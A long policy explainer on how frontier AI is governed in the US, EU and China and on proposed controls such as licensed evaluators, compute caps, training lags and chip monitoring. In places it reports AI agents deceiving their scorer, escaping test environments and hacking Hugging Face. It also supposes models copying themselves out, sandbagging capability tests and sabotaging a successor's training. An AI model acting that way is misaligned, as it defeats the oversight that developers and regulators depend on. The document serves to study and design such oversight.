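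The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive their scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack counts.

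New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes removed that ban.

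Both laws could be short-lived because the White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws. As of July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not yet enacted.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market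 in August 2025 into compliance.

A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law in some other way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

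The Commission may soon use these powers. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, after they disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

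The act exempts research and testing before release, which gives the companies a plausible defence. Some lawyers think the exemption puts July's attack outside the Commission's authority. Opposing lawyers could point out that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters probably meant planned trials. The act's preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble can't override a law's articles. If the companies' reading prevails, the strongest regulator in this field will have little power over a model until its developer decides to sell it.

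### China

China's main binding rules for AI models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and require providers to use lawful, accurately labelled training data and protect users' personal information. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, in practice before launch. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

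China's rules for AI developers mostly address political and social dangers, such as content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, and false information. They set no threshold for loss of control and don't require tests for it. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 warns that AI could escape human control, but it isn't binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 says the state will strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't tell developers what to do about catastrophic risk.

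Unlike the Interim Measures, China's research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, can apply before a company offers its AI to the public. They can also apply earlier in development than most Western laws. An ethics committee must approve certain projects before work starts, and outside experts must review the committee's decision. These projects include models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. Officials could in principle use the rules against a dangerous training run, but the rules weren't written with superintelligence in mind and contain no test of whether people could control it.

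### What the rules cover and what they miss

| Rule | Whom it covers | When it applies | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Mainly internal use and release | Its executives, sometimes outside reviewers | Internal investigation |
| White House accord | Six companies | Training and deployment | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |
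| June 2026 order | Companies that agree to take part | Before release | US government | Terms unpublished |
| US export controls | Suppliers of controlled technology to foreigners | Mainly release | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Internal use and release | California officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 2027, much like SB 53 | New York officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
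| EU AI Act | Companies selling general-purpose models in the EU | From release; earlier stages disputed | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal |
| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services in China | Before and after public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Warnings, suspension |

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. Suppose an American developer trained a model far stronger than any public one and spent a year using it to design the next. California would receive summaries of the developer's own risk assessments, and if the developer had signed the accord, an auditor it chose should examine its controls. The Commission's authority would be unclear. No official would have clear power to halt the work on safety grounds, even though recursive self-improvement would probably begin with this kind of internal use.

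Much of the checking also happens out of public view. California keeps the risk summaries confidential, the federal government hasn't published its testing framework, and companies can redact what evaluators write. Some of this secrecy protects real secrets, but it leaves voters and rival companies unable to tell whether a developer is keeping its commitments.

People who think the existing rules are enough can point out that ordinary law already applies to AI developers. A company can be sued, for example, if its negligence lets its agents damage someone else's business. The Commerce Department got two models off the market without a new AI law. Voluntary rules can change in weeks, while a detailed statute might be out of date before it took effect. Companies also copy one another's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and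 describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Within about three weeks of Amodei's promise to embed evaluators, Altman had matched it and six companies had signed an accord calling for outside assessment.

These are good reasons to expect the rules to handle harms that are limited and visible. The rules work much less well for an irreversible catastrophe, because lawsuits and fines come afterwards, and no court could make a company pay for the loss of humanity's future. A promise can also become weaker when another company copies it, as the limits on OpenAI's assessors show. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and his essay proposes legislation.

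The attack on Hugging Face shows roughly how much the newer rules add. OpenAI had left its monitoring off during the evaluation, and the accord now calls for an internal team to catch such lapses. An evaluator with full access might also have heard about the agents' earlier escapes in May and asked why nobody had acted on them. But the evaluator could only have warned OpenAI's managers, who would still have decided whether to stop the agents.

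## What guardrails are proposed for more capable systems?

Most proposals for stronger systems would give someone outside the company building them the power to stop it. The mildest would only let outsiders see what a developer is doing, and the strictest would ban superintelligence worldwide. A stricter rule can be easier to enforce, because an inspector can much more easily find out whether a data centre is training a model than whether that model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe.

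### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap or happen in a different order.

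A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic has. The second probably needs government help, because American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. The third depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

Amodei's November essay adds five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises them:

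1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just before release.
2. The government, or outside testers it licenses, tests frontier models and can block both releases and training.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
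5. The government blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

In a second post, Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capability research, but he now prefers capability thresholds, which reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. A regulator would then have to measure safety as well as capability, and evaluators are much better at measuring capability.

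Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the limits as safeguards improve. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role and described no means of enforcement. There is also no agreed scale for how far a system surpasses people, and today's models can solve famous mathematical problems but still make poor employees.

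### Who chooses the evaluators

Evaluators are among the easiest guardrails to introduce because they need little new technology and don't slow AI development by themselves. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that they would be independent. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator at Anthropic would do similar work to the company's own staff, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, and would eventually apply for a job there. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

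The Enron case suggests that a legal requirement for outside evaluation isn't enough. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Someone also has to act on what the evaluators find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

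### The two American bills

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety frameworks.

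The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the department to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

In October, Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe how it differs.

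| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| What they can stop | Development or deployment | Release or use |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes |
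| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides many | Overrides many, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

If an evaluator discovered on a Friday that a model was copying itself to outside computers, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary order the company to stop that weekend. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to make its own case to a judge, who would not have to defer to either the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

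Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has tried to add containment rules since the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

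Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved in orders to halt a model. The Commerce Department forced two of the company's models off the market in June, and an official who can halt one company's model could use that power to punish a political opponent. Congress could limit this danger without making every emergency order wait for a court. For example, an order could take effect immediately and lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

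In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and said the draft left out some things the company wanted. Amodei's essay six weeks later was much stricter. He called for a power to block training and argued that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Until Anthropic publishes new legislative text, nobody can tell how much of this it will lobby for.

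### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks complained in September that leading companies want rules that favour themselves. The simplest version of this complaint is that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a $50 billion company's revenue but 20% of a $100 million company's. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by basing its requirements on how much a company spends on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

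A company could still shape the rules to suit itself, for example by helping to write the tests that its rivals must pass. Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but this is less convincing for the waiting period, which would most hurt the company with the best new model. Anthropic's October draft is better evidence for Sacks's complaint, because it would have made Anthropic's own models harder to stop.

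Other companies have objected to the rules themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump, who opposes strong regulation, could veto whatever they pass.

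### Four ways to slow AI research

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that would slow frontier development directly.

| Rule | Example | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|
| A lag on models used for AI research | 9 months | Which models are doing AI research, and how old they are |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | What the company's chips are doing |
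| A cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous the company's work is |
| A temporary pause | All compute goes to customers | Whether any chips are doing something else |

**The lag.** Amodei's waiting period is a short version of this rule. Both delay the moment when a new model starts helping to build its successor. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model that researchers may use has this fraction of the newest model's horizon:

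2^(−lag in months / 3.6)

A 60-day wait leaves them with 68% of the newest horizon, a 90-day wait with 57% and a nine-month lag with 18%. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which leaves 92%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January.

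Auditors can easily check when a model finished training, but deciding what counts as AI research is harder. If an engineer asks the newest model to fix software that both serves customers and trains models, the request might or might not count. Auditors would have to read records of what the models were doing.

Under the rule, the public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, and a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage its successor's training. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate AI research have less reason to object, because the lag would barely slow research if they were right.

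A Californian bill, SB 27, would combine a lag with a limit on the share of compute spent on frontier research, starting in April 2027. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December, and it doesn't yet specify how long the lag or how large the share would be. The AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and supports it. But in *Analyzing SB 27*, the group's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could avoid both restrictions by using models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts. A new small model may already be better than the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. Companies could also choose how to count their compute, and no independent party would have to check their figures for the first 18 months.

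**Compute shares.** If 70% of compute went to customers and 25% to safety research, 5% would remain for improving capabilities. Auditors inside the company would check how the compute was used. Chip use is easier to measure than how dangerous a system is, but a regulator would still struggle to separate safety research from capability research because many projects involve both.

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its rivals. However, researchers might avoid running safety experiments on the company's best models for fear of revealing secrets. The group would therefore start by requiring companies to spend at least 5% of their compute on safety, and raise the minimum once the rules worked. It would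 also forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since a company could otherwise pass off training work as serving customers.

A fixed share of compute becomes less effective as a limit when companies buy more chips. On Gan's assumptions, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 5% would initially slow that research to about a third of its speed. But if total compute doubled every six months, the 5% share would provide as much compute as the original 50% after about 20 months. The regulator would need to keep measuring capabilities and tightening the shares. Companies might respond by making their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could try to detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested skills.

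This rule could also harm open models. A developer that gives its weights away may have few paying customers on its own chips, so it would struggle to use 70% of those chips to serve customers. Capability thresholds are a greater threat to open models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a law requiring safeguards that users can't remove would in effect ban open models above the threshold. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei over open models throughout 2026. The case for exempting open models is strongest when they are well behind the frontier, where most of these proposals wouldn't apply anyway.

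The AI Futures Project thinks a **cap on risk** would be the best rule if regulators could carry it out well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could comply by slowing down, choosing a safer design, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

The example limit is not at all cautious. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have a chance of catastrophe of

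1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The group compares its limit to the American standard for aircraft, which allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. The group chose this limit because it thought the United States could meet it and stay ahead of China, not because the risk is acceptable.

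A regulator can't measure this risk the way it can measure compute. Suppose five assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The average is about 2.4%, so the company fails, although four of the five think it meets the limit. The government could pass or fail a company by changing the assessors. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies would pressure assessors, and that a malicious government could abuse this rule more easily than a compute limit that applied equally to everyone.

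The simplest version of **a pause** would require companies to use all their compute for customers or leave it idle. This is the strictest of the four rules but one of the easiest to check, because it would allow no training. Companies could still collect data for later training, and their staff could find ways to run models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation while it developed a better rule. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

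Any of these rules could work differently if China kept racing. Gan finds that a lag or a monthly risk cap would lower the chance that American AI causes a catastrophe but raise the chance of one worldwide. Both rules slow the United States mostly at the end, when a rival could catch up by building very dangerous systems of its own. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project, however, prefers the risk cap because it considers a slowdown most valuable late in development. The choice therefore depends partly on how China would respond.

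### International limits

**Red lines.** The lightest international limits would forbid particular abilities or uses of AI without otherwise slowing development. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several such limits, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The United States and China have agreed that people should control nuclear launches, but they haven't adopted a comparable rule for AI development.

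Agreeing on a principle is easier than writing a rule that inspectors can enforce. A company could meet a requirement for human approval by having an employee approve every change that an AI system proposed, even if nobody understood the changes. Inspectors might also not discover that a system could copy itself until it had done so. Red lines therefore need tests that detect an ability before it becomes dangerous, and governments would have to agree on the tests as well as the principle.

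**Licensing.** If one country required a licence to train AI models, a company could move abroad to avoid it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license its own developers, and members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification. A company that moved to escape the rules could then lose most of its customers. But neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept an international body's judgment of its own regulator. Licences could also protect the few companies that already held them from competition.

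**Compute caps.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and far below what developers now use for frontier models. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would put inspectors in charge of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

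The two limits are consistent with each other. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need around five years to reach 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take three months on about 32,000 of these chips, which would be much harder to hide than 16.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed compute cap. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If this continued for two years, a developer could get the same performance with an eighth of the compute. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which would require governments to monitor what researchers study as well as what they run. Research is harder to monitor than chips because an algorithm can be small enough to email.

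In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas the American bills would require the government to show that a model is an imminent danger. Soares and Yudkowsky also want a ban, but Amodei opposes one.

Nobody knows exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, so a ban would have to stop development well short of it. It would need a compute cap or a capability threshold, and would share the weaknesses of whichever one governments chose. To avoid concentrating power, it would also have to cover governments, including their military projects. A superintelligence controlled by one government could be more dangerous to everyone else than several controlled by competing companies.

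### Monitoring chips and data centres

Governments can track advanced chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could record the chips as they left the factory and count them again in data centres. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because satellites can see the buildings and power lines. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is enough to supply a small city.

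Smuggled chips would be missing from the count. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This could help enforce export controls now and a treaty later.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, devices that monitor data passing between chips. Chips that are training a large model constantly exchange updates, while chips that are answering customers' questions can work in small, separate groups. Restricting the connections between groups could therefore make large-scale training impractical. The distinction is less clear in post-training, because a model then spends much of its time producing answers for grading, which looks a lot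 like serving customers.

Yonadav Shavit proposed another method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later explain how it had trained the model, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the process to see whether they got the same result. The developer would have to reveal some details to the inspectors but wouldn't have to publish its model.

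None of these methods would work on chips that inspectors didn't know about, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". If a country with two million H100s hid 5% of them, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the chips. The group wants governments to start limiting dark compute now, before an agreement is in place.

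### Why verification gets harder during a pause

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only at audited sites. Both countries publish their research.

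Under Plan A, the time a country has to respond to cheating would shrink as its rival acquired more chips, a problem Gan describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his example, that time falls from 12 months to 8.6 in the first year, so inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time at the start but too late a year later. If both countries had the same amount of compute, the country behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start.

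Detection doesn't have to be certain to discourage cheating. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating at the start, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of cooperation. But a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudge the odds, has a 68% chance of success. Raising the chance of detection above about 49% would make monitoring cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. An agreement could therefore be in both countries' interests and still offer weak protection against a reckless government.

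With the payoffs Gan invented, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need much better terms or a limit on the number of new chips. The AI Futures Project also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could race ahead with its accumulated chips if the agreement collapsed.

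Gan also assumes that overtaking a rival's paused systems is decisive in itself. In his example, a country that cheats from the start overtakes them, but the original leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The shrinking response time matters most if a temporary lead would let the cheater do serious damage.

A successful pause would also need a plan for its end. Gan finds that a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can prevent a disaster in the other. If the second country instead finishes development with weaker safety measures, the chance falls only to 79%.
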